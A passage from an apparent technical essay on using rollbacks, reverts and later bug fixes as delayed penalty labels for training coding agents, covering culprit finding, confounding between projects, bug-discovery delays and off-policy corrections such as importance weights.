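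At the largest scale, a rollback alone is almost useless as a label. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September, according to figures quoted in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026). If a company deployed 30,000 changes a day in hourly batches, each deployment would contain about 1,250. Penalizing every change in a failed deployment would then penalize more than a thousand harmless changes for each harmful one.

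### Finding the culprit

Google has the same problem before its software reaches customers. *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Dorward, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) explains that the company runs many tests only on selected versions, because testing every commit exhaustively would take too much computing power. When a test passes on one selected version and fails on the next, any commit added in between could be responsible. Google calls the responsible commit the culprit and searches for it automatically.

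The simplest search is bisection, the halving method that `git bisect` uses. After its rollback, the shop can use a payment with one of the affected cards as the test. Bisection then tries versions 10, 15, 12 and 13, where each version contains all the commits up to that number. Versions 10 and 12 pass and versions 13 and 15 fail, so commit 13 caused the failure.

The search can go wrong if the test is flaky, meaning that its results vary even though nothing has changed (Ziftci and Cavalcanti, *De-Flake Your Tests*). *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) treats every test at Google as at least slightly flaky, since even a sound test can fail if its machine runs out of memory or time.

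A single false failure can make bisection blame the wrong author. If version 10 fails by accident, bisection discards commits 11 to 20, including the real culprit. It then tests versions 5, 7, 8 and 9, which all pass, and blames commit 10. If the test falsely fails 10% of the time on good code, bisection blames a harmless commit in 22% of searches, averaged over the 20 possible positions of the culprit. If the rate is 2%, it does so in about 5%.

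Henderson and colleagues found that running the test several times on each version improves accuracy only up to a point, while every extra run uses more computing resources. They developed a method that uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each commit is the culprit. It also allows for the possibility that no commit is the culprit and the original failure happened by chance. Ordinary bisection doesn't, so it would have identified commit 20 as the culprit even if none of the shop's 20 commits had broken anything.

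Here is how the method would treat the five misleading results above. At the start, each of the 20 commits and the "no culprit" option have the same probability, 1 in 21. The later passes rule out commits 1 to 9. The failure at version 10 is certain if commit 10 is the culprit, but has only a 10% chance under each of the 11 remaining possibilities. The probability that commit 10 is the culprit is therefore

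1 / (1 + 11 × 0.1) ≈ 48%

So the method would keep testing, and a pass at version 10 or 11 would rule out commit 10 as the cause. On more than 13,000 real test breakages at Google, the method identified the responsible commits more accurately than ordinary bisection.

Google's method can also start with better estimates than equal probabilities. It first excludes commits that changed no files the test depends on, since they can't have affected the test. It then bases the starting probabilities of the remaining commits on how closely their changed files are connected to the test.

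The method assumes that a test never passes on broken code, which is risky here because intermittent faults violate that assumption. If the shop's test happened to pass on version 15, the method would set the probability that commit 13 caused the fault to zero, and no later result could raise it. The blame would then fall on a later, harmless commit, or on none. To handle such faults, the formula needs to include a small probability that broken code passes.

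### Reverting automatically

Once a search has identified a culprit commit, a program can revert it without waiting for a person. This gets the main code working again quickly, but a sensible revert requires weaker evidence than a fair penalty does.

For example, suppose that leaving a broken commit in the main code wastes six hours of colleagues' time, while reverting a harmless one wastes two hours of its author's time. If *q* is the probability that a suspected commit is broken, reverting is worthwhile when 6q is greater than 2(1 − q), or when *q* is above 25%. A company could reasonably revert a commit that is probably harmless, because restoring it later takes little work. If a laboratory then collected these reverts from the repository, they would look the same as reverts by a developer who had found a fault.

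The laboratory can avoid this by storing the probability behind each automatic revert and checking the result. The test should pass after the revert and fail again when the commit is reapplied to a separate copy of the code. If the test is flaky, the laboratory needs to repeat both checks. If the test still fails after the revert, the program can restore the commit and the laboratory can cancel the penalty.

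### Severity, cost and speed

Incident records often distinguish a change that moved a button from one that stopped customers from paying, which a list of reverts doesn't. They may show how many payments failed, for how long, and how much revenue the company lost. After serious incidents, many companies also investigate and record the cause, which gives a better label than a rollback or a line trace.

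These costs could set the size of the penalty. If the failed payments cost the shop 12,000 euros and the misplaced button cost 20 euros of a developer's time, a proportional penalty would be 600 times larger for the failed payments, and a few expensive incidents would dominate training. Using the logarithm of the cost reduces the ratio to about three. Either way, part of the cost depends on things the agent didn't control, such as how busy the shop was that afternoon.

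Some production failures also provide evidence quickly. In DORA's survey, 56% of respondents said a commit reaches production within a week, and 57% said they recover from a failed deployment within a day. A commit that crashes the checkout could therefore get a label in about a week, whereas the shop's cache was reverted after 64 days. The cache fault would still have surfaced slowly, because the server returned prices that looked normal and no alarm went off.

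### Failures that leave no revert

Feature flags can hide a failure from anyone who looks only at the repository. If the agent's new checkout code had been behind a feature flag, the staff would have switched it off and left the other 19 commits running, with no rollback or revert. Months later, a developer might delete the unused code in a commit called "Remove old checkout setting", which looks like routine tidying.

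A log of feature flags would give a laboratory better evidence than rollbacks do, because switching off one feature points to far fewer commits than rolling back a release. But companies also switch off features that work perfectly, for example because a new page design led to fewer sales than the old one. As with reverts, the laboratory needs to know why the feature was switched off.

Production records also cover only some software. Many open-source projects are libraries that other people build into their own programs, so they have no deployments of their own to roll back. Companies that have such records rarely publish them, so outsiders can't easily check how accurate the labels are.

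### When managers watch the rate

A team can improve its change failure rate without improving its code. If nine of a team's 50 deployments in a quarter fail, its rate is 18%. Adding 50 successful deployments that only correct spelling mistakes lowers the rate to 9%. The team can also lower the rate by describing a hotfix as planned work or, if the company's dashboard counts only rollbacks, by switching off a feature flag instead of rolling back.

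It is unclear how often teams do this deliberately. Viktor Farcic of the DevOps Paradox podcast says in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) that every technical metric is gamed, but this is one practitioner's opinion. Some of the behaviour that lowers the rate is legitimate. Smaller deployments make faulty changes easier to find, and switching off one feature disrupts customers less than rolling back 20 commits.

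DORA advises teams to compare an application with its own past and says they don't always need precise figures. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *DORA metrics*, recommends using the measures for team discussion and learning rather than building elaborate dashboards. It also treats a worsening rework rate as an early warning about AI-written code. Rough figures are good enough for these uses, as long as they are honest.

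A training penalty requires more precise records and gives people a new reason to be careless with them. If managers judge a team by its change failure rate, staff have an incentive to leave borderline failures unrecorded, and each omission removes a penalty the agent should have received. A laboratory can limit this by collecting data on rollbacks, feature-flag changes and incidents directly from the systems that produce it, and by keeping this data out of the figures managers use to judge the team.

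## Does a bad outcome measure the agent or its circumstances?

Even a correct flag depends on more than code quality. The online shop found the fault in its exchange-rate cache because a customer noticed an old rate and complained. In a shop with ten customers, the same code might have run for years without a complaint. An agent can also get more flags because its tasks are harder, the project is fragile, or nobody reviews its work closely.

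Statisticians call a circumstance a confounder if it influences both who does the work and how the work turns out. If a company gives one agent its payment code and another its documentation, the first agent will probably cause more failures even if it is the better programmer. Several studies from 2026 tracked agents' code after it was merged and tried to account for such differences.

### Fixes that follow a merge

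Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs soon after a merge. They counted a later PR as a "candidate fix" if it was labelled as a fix, was merged into the same repository within 30 days, and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that nearly every PR changes, such as changelogs. Candidate fixes followed 22.9% of 4,505 merged agent PRs.

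A shared file is weak evidence, so the researchers checked whether each candidate repaired something that the first PR had introduced. Two of them independently labelled 50 pairs of PRs and agreed on 45. They read the titles, descriptions, commit messages and changes to the shared files. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then labelled the other 4,716 pairs. To test the model, one researcher labelled 50 new pairs for agent PRs and 50 for human PRs. In each group, the researcher agreed with the model on 27 of the 30 pairs it had marked as direct fixes, a precision of 90%.

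Verified fixes followed only 4.5% of the agent PRs, and four in five PRs with a candidate fix had no verified one. If a laboratory penalized an agent whenever somebody later fixed a file the agent had changed, the penalty would mostly measure how often people fix things in that file. But the 4.5% is probably too low, because it leaves out repairs made in other files or after 30 days.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes after 3.68% of agent PRs and 2.34% of human PRs in the months for which they had both kinds. The odds of a fix (the chance of a fix divided by the chance of none) were 1.59 times as high for agent PRs as for human ones. When the researchers compared agents and humans separately within each of 218 repositories and combined the results, the odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

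The ratio barely changed, which suggests that working in more troublesome projects doesn't by itself explain why agents' work needed more fixes. Agents may still have had different tasks, since the comparison didn't separate new features from, say, documentation.

### How quickly lines change

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, counted lines instead of PRs. They followed the lines that agents and humans added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or deleted them, and classified the purpose of each later commit.

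The study's main measure is the hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line unchanged so far will change in the next short period, such as a day. If 10 of every 10,000 unchanged human-written lines change on a given day, and 15 of every 10,000 unchanged agent-written lines do, the hazard ratio is 1.5. The method can use lines that are still unchanged when the study ends without assuming they will stay unchanged.

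There was no clear difference between agents and humans in the rate at which their lines were changed for any reason (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agent lines received corrective maintenance, which is mostly bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. These models compared lines within the same repository and adjusted for file type, such as source code or tests.

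The 46% is uncertain because its confidence interval runs from 2% to 108% and the result depends on how researchers decide which commits are corrective. Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data. They found that agent code received corrective changes at a 32% lower rate than human code when they relied mainly on keywords, but at a 37% higher rate when they used labels from language models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

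Projects also vary widely around the average. In one repository that Rahman and colleagues studied, later commits modified 17% of the agents' lines and 93% of the human lines; in another, the figures were 73% and 1%. Xia and Miller estimated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and attributed practically all of the variation between the estimates to real differences rather than chance.

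Review explained a little of this variation. Projects with a 10-percentage-point higher share of PRs merged without review had a hazard ratio for agent code that was about 6% higher. This ratio covers changes of any kind, so it doesn't show that unreviewed code needed more bug fixes. Together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation. A laboratory therefore couldn't correct a penalty well using a few facts about each project, and it needs to compare changes from the same project instead.

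### The same lines, different answers

The study by Rahman and colleagues shows most clearly how much the method matters. They analysed the same 854,139 lines, from 2,802 merged PRs in 215 repositories, in 88 ways. The analyses differed, for example, in how they followed a line through later edits, whether a large PR counted for more than a small one, and whether renaming a variable counted as a change. Half compared Devin's code with human code, and the other half compared code from four other agents, as a group, with human code.

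Twenty-two analyses compared Devin's lines of code with human lines from any repository, and another 22 compared them only with human lines from the same repository. The table shows how many analyses found that Devin's code changed later or sooner than human code.

| Comparison | How lines count | Later | No clear difference | Sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across repositories | As independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
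| Across repositories | Grouped by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Within repositories | As independent | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Within repositories | Grouped by repository | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Lines in one repository often change together, because a single commit can rewrite hundreds of them. Treating each line as independent evidence therefore makes an analysis look far more certain than it should. In one comparison across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent. Grouping the lines by repository widened the interval to 0.43 to 1.89. The three remaining "sooner" results were no more than chance would produce, judging by tests with shuffled PR labels.

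A few large changes can also skew the result. One PR contained 42% of Devin's lines, and very few of them changed later. Excluding that PR raised the hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, although neither figure differed significantly from 1. A reward that counted lines could be skewed in the same way, so counting each merged change once is safer.

The last row of the table doesn't show whether Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 repositories contained both, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about threefold. For the other four agents, there were 128 shared repositories, and agent code lasted longer than human code in 11 of the 22 within-repository analyses, mainly because of GitHub Copilot.

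Comparing PRs within the same repositories can reverse a result. When Rahman and colleagues counted whole PRs over 30 days, later commits had modified 51.7% of Devin's PRs and 46.0% of human PRs. But within the 31 shared repositories, Devin's PRs had lower odds of modification than human PRs.

Merge rates can also reflect differences between repositories. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* examined PRs that developers opened under their own names but whose commits contained traces of an agent. Projects merged 87.4% of these PRs and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same repositories, however, they merged the agent-assisted PRs 4.0 percentage points less often.

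### Tasks, size, review and use

Differences in task type, like differences between repositories, can make comparisons between agents unfair. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), projects accepted 84.0% of agents' PRs for routine chores but only 55.4% of those for performance improvements. This gap was much larger than the differences between agents within most types of task.

Agents also do different mixes of work. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier study of the same lines, found that new features made up 47.3% of Devin's PRs and 39.5% of human ones. Yet adjusting for task type as well as repository hardly changed the results. For the four other agents, the hazard ratio moved from 0.76 to 0.77. Task type may matter less for later changes than for acceptance, or labels such as "fix" and "feature" may be too broad to capture how hard a task is.

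Larger changes are more likely to contain faults. *Not All Agents Are Equal* describes size as "the confound to watch", since the median PR by Claude Code changed 495 lines and the median human PR changed 52. If every changed line had a 0.02% chance of introducing a fault, 1.0% of 52-line changes would introduce at least one, compared with 9.4% of 495-line changes.

A laboratory should not remove this difference completely, because an agent partly chooses how much code to write. If it writes 500 lines for a task that needs 50, it is responsible for the additional faults. The laboratory should therefore adjust for the size of the task rather than the length of the agent's code. If the agent has made eight attempts at a task, the length of the shortest one that passes the tests is a reasonable estimate of how much code the task needs.

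Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, across all repositories, agent PRs with a later fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within a repository, however, a PR with ten times as many review items as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, after allowing for the number of files. A plausible explanation is that projects with little review let more faults through, while reviewers within a project have more to discuss when a change is difficult.

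Reviewers also decide which changes get merged and can therefore fail later. In the data behind *Not All Agents Are Equal*, projects merged 83% of Codex's PRs but only 43% of Copilot's. If reviewers rejected Copilot's worst PRs, its merged PRs are better than its usual work. Comparing only merged changes would then partly reward an agent for having strict reviewers.

None of these studies measured how many people used the code. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of a flag is the chance of a fault multiplied by the chance that somebody finds it. Suppose two agents each introduce a fault in 10% of their changes. One works on a shop's checkout, where customers find 80% of faults, and the other works on a yearly tax report, where only 20% are found. The first agent gets flagged for 8% of its changes and the second for 2%, although their work is equally good.

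A file's history partly indicates how active that part of the project is. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files would change again after an agent had edited them. A simple model that used only the file's size and number of recent changes reached an AUC of 0.78, while models that used the code itself reached about 0.70. Apparently, much of what happens to a file after the merge can be predicted without looking at what the agent wrote.

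### A penalty relative to similar changes

A fairer penalty compares each change with others of the same task type in the same repository. In an invented example, two agents fix bugs in two of a company's repositories. One repository contains old, heavily used payment code, and the other contains a simple reporting tool.

| | Agent A: flagged / merged | Agent B: flagged / merged | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
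| Payment code | 16 / 80 (20%) | 5 / 20 (25%) | 21% |
| Reporting tool | 1 / 20 (5%) | 8 / 80 (10%) | 9% |
| Total | 17 / 100 (17%) | 13 / 100 (13%) | 15% |

Agent A has a lower rate of flagged changes than agent B in both repositories. A raw penalty of 1 for each flagged change still ranks B higher, because A loses 17 points and B loses 13. A has more flags in total only because it does most of the work on the payment code.

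To correct for this, the laboratory can subtract the usual rate of flags from the penalty:

R = T − λ(D − d)

As before, T is the reward for passing the tests and λ is the size of the penalty. D is 1 for a flagged change and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the share of flagged changes for that repository and task type. With λ = 1, a flagged change to the payment code loses 0.79 points and an unflagged one gains 0.21. In the reporting tool, a flagged change loses 0.91 points and an unflagged one gains 0.09.

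At the average rates, agent A's mix of work would produce 80 × 0.21 + 20 × 0.09 = 18.6 flags, and agent B's would produce 11.4. A has 17 flags, 1.6 fewer than expected, and B has 13, 1.6 more than expected. The corrected penalty therefore ranks A above B.

This correction matters most when a lab compares two agents or two versions of one agent. It also matters for a judge model trained on past outcomes from many projects. If the training labels are raw flags, the judge could learn to give low scores to anything in the payment code, however well written.

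The correction does much less for an agent that learns only from its own current attempts. Adding the same amount to the reward of every possible change for one task doesn't alter the average update, because the probabilities of those changes must add up to 1, so they can't all become less likely. Subtracting *d* only makes the updates less noisy, and in the example it reduces the variance of the penalty by just 3%. But the average update stays the same only if the version being trained made the changes. Late outcomes often come from changes made by an older version, and then an uncorrected penalty can push the model away from whatever that version used to do in fragile projects.

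### Differences within a group

Narrow groups allow fair comparisons, but many will contain only a few changes. If one of five changes has a flag, the group's rate is 20%, which may be due to chance. One remedy is to mix each group's rate with the overall rate. Suppose 5% of all changes have flags, and the laboratory gives the overall rate the weight of 20 changes. The estimate for the small group is then (1 + 20 × 0.05) / (5 + 20), or 8%. The more changes a group contains, the more its own rate affects the estimate.

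The changes an agent is compared against also need checking. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, automation bots had opened about a third of the PRs that appeared to come from humans. Bots mostly update dependencies, so an agent that writes new infrastructure shouldn't have to match the rate at which their changes are flagged.

Changes should also come from about the same period. Rahman and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.95 for Devin's code in their earlier study, but 0.61 when they included only PRs merged from mid-May 2025 onwards. They suggest that part of the apparent difference between Devin and the other agents may reflect when projects merged their PRs.

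Comparing agents only within the same repository, task type and month can still group a spelling fix with a deadlock fix. People may choose the agent they trust most for the deadlock, which would give the best agent the worst record. The comparison also doesn't correct for how much people use each part of the code, because the checkout and the tax report may be in the same repository. Logs that count how often each function runs could help correct for usage, but no log records how hard a task was.

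A laboratory that controls task assignment can compare two versions of its agent without guessing at the effect of circumstances. If it assigns incoming tasks to them at random, difficult tasks and busy files are spread evenly between them on average. This takes many tasks because bad outcomes are rare. If 4.5% of one version's changes need verified fixes and 3% of the other's do, the laboratory would need about 2,500 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also count the PRs that reviewers reject, since a version could otherwise look safer only because reviewers had stopped more of its bad changes.

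## How long do bad outcomes take to appear, and what does the delay do to training?

Most reverts come within days or weeks of the change, but a bug can go unnoticed for months or years. By the time someone finds it, the lab has usually replaced the model that wrote the code. Training the new model directly on the old model's mistakes is risky, so bug labels that arrive this late are easier to use for other purposes, such as choosing training data.

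### Reverts

Shimagaki and colleagues measured the number of days between each reverted commit and its revert. The lower five rows give the median for commits reverted for particular reasons.

| Days until the revert | Sony X | Sony Y | Android Lollipop | Android Marshmallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, all reverts | 35 | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Slowest quarter took at least | 91 | 55 | 5 | 8 |
| Longest | 769 | 834 | 1,190 | 1,180 |
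| Compilation error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Introducing bugs | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporary workaround | 43 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| User feedback | 83 | 37 | 32 | 22 |
| Obsolete solution | 82 | 35 | 67 | 28 |

Sony's reverts took longer mainly because it kept workarounds in place until suppliers had delivered permanent fixes and Sony had tested them carefully. In all four projects, when a team's own tests exposed a bug, the team typically reverted the change within a week.

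A quick revert is therefore more likely to be the author's fault. A short observation window can raise precision, but it misses the bugs that users report. Suppose a project has 100 reverts: 30 for bugs that the team's tests found, 10 for bugs that users reported, and 60 for sound designs that became obsolete. The next table uses Sony Y's medians for these three reasons and assumes that the daily chance of a revert stays constant within each group.

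| Observation window | Reverts seen | Author at fault | Precision | User-reported bugs seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30 | 22 | 74% | 1 of 10 |
| 30 days | 61 | 34 | 56% | 4 of 10 |
| 90 days | 88 | 38 | 43% | 8 of 10 |
| No limit | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10 of 10 |

The one-week window has the best precision, but it adds the least to the rewards that laboratories already use. More thorough testing before the merge could have caught many of the faults behind quick reverts, such as broken builds and failed tests. The online shop's exchange-rate cache passed its tests, and a 30-day window would miss both the fix on day 50 and the revert on day 64.

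### Hidden bugs

Follow-up fixes also start quickly. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the first fixes made within 30 days of a merge came in the first week. Xia and Miller followed code for longer and also found that fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks.

Many bugs take much longer. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) examined two collections of real bugs, one from Java projects and one from Python. Developers fixed a large number on the same day or within a week, but most of the others lasted up to a few months or years. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites an earlier study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, in which discovery took from one day to more than 11 years, with medians typically close to 90 days or lower.

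The Linux kernel has the most detailed records, because many fixes name the commit that introduced the bug. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed about 125,000 such records. The median time from introduction to fix was 0.7 years and the mean was 2.1 years. 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years. One leak lasted 19 years, partly because reproducing it required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

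Qu also reports that developers fixed 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with 0% of those introduced in 2010, and calls this real progress. Much of the increase may come from better records, because kernel developers began marking fixes this way in 2013. A bug introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011 would normally be missing from the data.

Waiting longer reveals more bugs, but each extra month reveals fewer than the last. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) found that 58% of the fixes made after a kernel release came more than 200 days later. Beyond 200 days, the total number of fixes grew roughly with the cube root of the time since release, so doubling the wait adds about a quarter more fixes.

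Fixing a bug can take months even after someone notices a failure. *SoK* (2026) measured the time from a kernel bug's first observed crash to its patch. The median was 35 days and the mean was 138, and 13% of the bugs took more than a year. Data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordination, had a median of 15 days. In Qu's data, the median time from introduction to fix for race conditions of all kinds was 2.6 years, so most of that time probably passed before anyone saw a failure.

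These figures include only bugs that somebody fixed, so they understate the delay. The kernel is also an extreme case because it has old code and drivers for rare hardware. A busy online shop would find many of its bugs sooner.

Developers may find their own bugs sooner, too. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* reports that kernel bugs fixed by their original author lasted 0.88 years on average, about a third as long as those fixed by someone else. In the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests (PRs) came from the same agent. If agents keep working on their own code, some labels may arrive earlier, although developers may just be fixing the bugs that are easiest to notice.

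### Penalizing a model that no longer exists

The update rule for reinforcement learning assumes on-policy data, meaning attempts produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. When a label arrives after 64 days, the model being trained is no longer the version that produced the attempt.

Suppose the version that wrote the shop's cache chose an in-memory cache 60% of the time, a database cache 30% and a single request for all rates 10%. By May, a newer version chooses the in-memory cache 10% of the time, the database cache 30% and the single request 60%. The in-memory cache appears in the old data six times as often as the new version would choose it, so training on that data without a correction would apply the penalty six times too often.

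Penalties are more dangerous than rewards when the training data is old. In a simple model with one score (logit) per choice, an update changes the chosen option's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the option's current probability. For a penalty, this factor is 0.4 when the model chooses the option 60% of the time and rises to 0.99 when it chooses it 1% of the time. A reward raises the probability, so its effect fades as the probability approaches 100%. On-policy training limits the damage from penalties because the model rarely tries an option with a probability of 1%. Old data can contain thousands of examples of that option, and each one pushes its probability closer to zero. Because all choices depend on the same weights, these needless updates can also disturb behaviour that was fine.

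### Importance weights

The standard correction multiplies each update by an importance weight, the probability of the change under the current policy π divided by its probability under the older policy μ:

w = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

The in-memory cache gets a weight of 10/60, or one sixth, and the single request gets a weight of 6. On average, the weighted data produces the same update as fresh data, since μ × (π/μ) = π. The lab has to record the old probabilities when the agent writes the code, or keep the old model to calculate them later.

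A language model writes a change in small pieces of text called tokens, and the probability of the whole change is the product of the token probabilities. The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio for each token. *VESPO* (2026) explains that the weight's variance grows exponentially with the length of the text, which makes the plain correction impractical. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the variance of the weight's logarithm after *t* tokens as tσ², where σ² is the variance for one token.

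Even tiny differences between the two models add up over many tokens. Suppose σ is 0.02, so that a typical token has become about 2% more or less likely, and the differences are independent. Under a standard approximation, *n* old attempts of *t* tokens are then equivalent to about n × exp(−tσ²) fresh ones. If each attempt has 1,000 tokens, 1,000 old attempts are equivalent to about 670 fresh ones. At 10,000 tokens they are equivalent to about 18, and at 20,000 to less than one. Nearly all the weights are then close to zero, and the update depends on a few attempts with very large weights. Coding agents that read files, run commands and rewrite code can easily produce attempts this long.

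Most remedies accept some error in return for stability. *EPIC* (2026) explains that cutting off extreme ratios introduces bias but lowers variance. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* proposes weighting each token only by the product of the ratios up to that point. This has lower variance than the full product, but the variance still grows along the text. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a change of 10,000 tokens with a true weight of 7, the mean is about 1.0002, which is very stable but corrects almost nothing.

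*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) found that limiting the size of each update is critical for stable training, while importance weights are not essential. But the paper is about training in which policy drift is otherwise kept under control. With labels from months ago, the policy has already drifted, and stable training could still teach the model to avoid mistakes that only the old model made.

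### How stale can the data be?

Researchers have tested training on stale data mainly because producing new attempts is slow. They often use GRPO, a method that scores each attempt against others at the same task, and measure staleness by how many times the model has been updated since it produced the data.

In several studies, training worked better with fresh data. In *BAPO* (2025), staler data made GRPO training less stable and reduced the variety of the model's answers faster. When *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) increased the number of updates per batch of attempts from 4 to 16, average accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested.

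Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that the largest stable learning rate, η in the update rule, was roughly inversely proportional to staleness, measured as the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates attempts. Ten times as many updates required a learning rate about ten times smaller. A lower rate sometimes only postponed the collapse. Unstable runs could also improve for a long time before collapsing, so a few weeks of rising scores would not show that training on late penalties was safe. The experiments used small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

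Other results are more encouraging. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gave a model 4,096 updates and varied how often the model generated new attempts. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.0 with four rounds of attempts and 45.7 with one. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) presents OAPL, an algorithm designed for stale data. OAPL remained effective with lags of more than 400 updates. On a coding benchmark, a model trained with OAPL matched the public model DeepCoder with a third as many generated attempts in training.

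The time 400 updates take depends on the laboratory. At ten minutes per update, they take less than three days, and the shop's 64 days correspond to more than 9,000 updates. At five hours per update, 64 days correspond to about 300, which is within the tested range. But these experiments mostly used problems whose answers a program can check. Reverts and traced bugs are much less reliable labels, and combining wrong penalties with stale data could do more damage than either problem alone.

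### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor avoids most of this problem because users respond to its Composer model within an hour. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates the model's weights. Cursor then runs tests to check that the new version is not worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so all or almost all of the data comes from the version being trained.

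Jackson and colleagues say they work this way because user feedback is already so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, and stale data would add to the difficulty. They also say stale data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Both reasons apply even more strongly to reverts, which are rarer than user replies and arrive weeks later.

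In A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, Cursor reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The results suggest that quick feedback can improve a model that people already use, but they are hard to judge because the post omits sample sizes, margins of error and how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. Faster answers may also account for some of the drop in complaints. The feedback loop would have missed the fault in the shop's cache, since the developer who asked for faster pages had no reason to complain in March.

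Cursor also limits staleness when it trains in simulated coding environments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company's main strategy for keeping training stable is to minimize how off-policy the attempts become. After every training step, Cursor sends new weights to the machines that generate attempts, and these machines can switch to them mid-attempt. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user responds. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result, and the delay would still be hours rather than months.

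### Uses that can wait

The delay matters much less for old code. Problems with a PR merged in 2022 have had four years to appear, so a lab can look up the outcome before using the PR in training.

The simplest use of reverts and later fixes is to filter training data. Laboratories use merged PRs as examples to imitate and as reference patches, and they can leave out those that teams later reverted or fixed. In the first section's invented project, 10 of the 100 merged changes were harmful. Removing the 15 flagged changes leaves 85, of which 4 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 10% to 4.7%. Filtering helps even though 9 of the 15 flags were wrong, because a wrong flag only removes one good example and doesn't teach the model to avoid sound code.

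Offline methods go further and learn from bad examples too. KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a mark of "good" or "bad" for each example, not several attempts at the same task. It compares the model being trained with a fixed reference copy. Let *r* be the logarithm of the change's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the copy. For a bad example, KTO increases

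σ(β(z − r))

where σ is here the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, β sets the sensitivity, and *z* estimates how far the trained model has moved from the copy overall. The slope of this function falls as a bad change becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the push is about 14 times weaker when *r* is 40 below *z* than when they are equal. KTO therefore limits the runaway penalties described above, and it doesn't need the old model's probabilities. But it still learns only from changes that older models or people made, and it can't tell whether the trained model's own alternatives are any better.

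A lab can also use the late labels to train a reward model, which predicts the outcome of a change from its code. The reward model then scores new attempts by the current agent, so the agent's training stays on-policy. It can also score all eight attempts at a task, even though at most one will be merged.

The choice of outcome affects how well such a model learns. The critics that Wang and colleagues trained reached an AUC of 0.69 for code survival but only 0.58 for merges. They suspect that survival depends less than merging does on factors such as reviewer availability. But each critic was scored on its own outcome, so survival may just be easier to predict.

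Any test of a reward model on past data has to account for the delay, which defect-prediction researchers call verification latency. *IRJIT* (2022) warns that ignoring it means training on data that would not be available in practice. For example, a model tested as if it were March 2026 should not be trained on the shop's revert in May.

Late outcomes can't destabilize training if a laboratory uses them only to evaluate its agents. They may arrive after the laboratory has replaced the version being evaluated, but they can still show whether faster measures point in the same direction. Xia and Miller compared how often agent and human code needed corrective changes, and found that the gap before day 21 was not statistically distinguishable from the gap after it. Three weeks may therefore be long enough to compare two groups of authors, even though many individual bugs will take far longer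 to appear.

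## What does it mean when nothing has gone wrong yet?

By 1 April, four weeks after the online shop merged its exchange-rate cache, no customer had complained and nobody had fixed or reverted the code. In a training set built that day, the change would have been *censored*, meaning that observation ended before any bad outcome appeared and the final outcome was still unknown.

A change that hasn't been reverted or linked to a bug may be harmless, or it may contain a fault that nobody has found yet and perhaps never will. Waiting longer helps only if somebody eventually finds the fault.

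Researchers often count a change as good if nothing has gone wrong yet. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a common practice for models that predict security flaws, in which commits traced to a known flaw count as vulnerable and all others count as safe. When they ran two automated searches for security fixes in the encryption library OpenSSL, only 16 commits were found by both, and each search found more than 100 that the other missed. Whenever a search misses a fix, the commit that introduced the flaw counts as safe.

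### Thirty merged fixes, measured again

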